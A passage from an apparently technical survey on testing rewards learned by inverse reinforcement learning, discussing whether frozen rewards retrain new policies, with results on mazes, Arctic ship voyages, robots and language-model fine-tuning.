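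A reward can pass some of these tests and fail others. The reward log π can train a new policy in the source environment, and can do so from any starting point if the expert's policy is known in every state, but it fails when actions have different effects. The X-shaped rewards that Szot and colleagues found cause problems mainly when the policy starts from new points. New goals are a fair test only if the reward takes the goal as input, as in their Fetch task, because a reward learned for one fixed target contains no information about any other.

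Most published tests of new dynamics also use a new policy, so a reward may fail because the dynamics changed or because it cannot train a new policy even in the original environment. Gleave and colleagues' state-only AIRL reward scored −27.3 in the original maze, where ambiguity does no harm, so ambiguity need not explain its score of −22.7 in the altered maze. Fu and colleagues' state-only reward, by contrast, trained good policies even after the wall moved. Running the test in the original environment first takes one more round of training and distinguishes the two causes.

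### Tests on ships, robots and language models

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, tested retraining with real demonstrations from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, which an agent crosses one at a time towards a given destination. They froze each reward, trained new agents on it, and measured how often these agents reached the destinations of ships left out of the training data. Random agents did so 8.9% of the time. The table also shows how well each method predicted the real ships' next moves, as a log-likelihood per decision (higher is better).

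| Reward | Prediction | New agents reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, maximum entropy | −1.76 | 17.5% |
| AIRL without the policy term | −1.49 | 59.1% |
| The same, with a code for each ship (PEMIRL) | −1.62 | 59.2% |
| Original PEMIRL program | −1.29 | 35.0% |
| GAIL's discriminator | −1.38 | 61.7% |
| Full AIRL, state-only | −1.43 | 80.9% |

The best predictor among these had one of the worst rewards for retraining, and its results varied widely between runs. The policy trained alongside the PEMIRL reward reached only 4.2% of its destinations, while new agents trained on that reward reached 59.2%. The old policy's score can therefore greatly underestimate how well a reward will train a new policy, as well as overestimate it. The old policy's poor performance may also explain why GAIL's discriminator and AIRL without the policy term did fairly well here. Their rewards fade only as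 the policy comes to match the expert, and a policy that reaches 4% of its goals is still far from doing so.

New agents trained on the linear reward reached up to 38.5% of the goals partway through training, then fell to 17.5% as they learned to stay where the reward was high. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that collects 0.1 per step by staying put can earn a discounted total of almost 10. Reporting only the best score during training would have hidden the drop.

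Reaching the goal is also an easier standard than sailing like the experts. Agents trained on the frozen AIRL and PEMIRL rewards took less direct routes than the ships. The linear reward followed the right corridor better but didn't bring agents to the goal. The map stayed the same, so the experiment tests new policies on new voyages but not new dynamics.

Some recent methods make a separate retraining test unnecessary because they finish the reward before any policy trains on it. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) extracts a training signal for the reward from a diffusion model of the expert's actions, then trains the policy once. Its ordinary benchmark score therefore already shows how well a new policy performs after training on a frozen reward. *ExpertGen* (2026) describes score-matching motion priors, which also freeze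 a diffusion model of the expert. The policy receives exp(−w · error), where the error measures how poorly its actions fit that model. But it also receives a separate task reward, so its success doesn't show that the learned part would be enough alone. In *GRACE* (2025), Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues had a language model write the reward as a program, and they report that it trained strong policies on simulated robots, grid worlds and Android phone tasks. A person can read such a program and look for errors like Mirage before training anything.

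Other recent work uses learned rewards to improve a policy that is already good, which is an easier task. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and Gruner, 2026) starts from a robot policy that copies the expert and chooses the initial reward so that this policy is optimal for it. This avoids the usual drop in performance when reinforcement learning begins, but the reward never has to train a policy from scratch. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary fine-tuning of a language model on expert answers is a special case of an inverse reinforcement learning method, so the fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token. Further training on this reward improved results on instruction-following benchmarks, but the model being trained was the one the reward came from.

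Nobody trains a large language model from random weights for such a test, so the closest equivalent is to start from the model as it was before it learned from the expert's answers. Wiliński and colleagues did this in some of their experiments, and PARED improved the model even without first fine-tuning it on those answers. But here too the policy was trained alongside its reward, because in PARED's adversarial training the discriminator learns to separate the expert's answers from the policy's own. To test the finished reward, one would freeze the discriminator from the end of such a run and use it to train the original model again.
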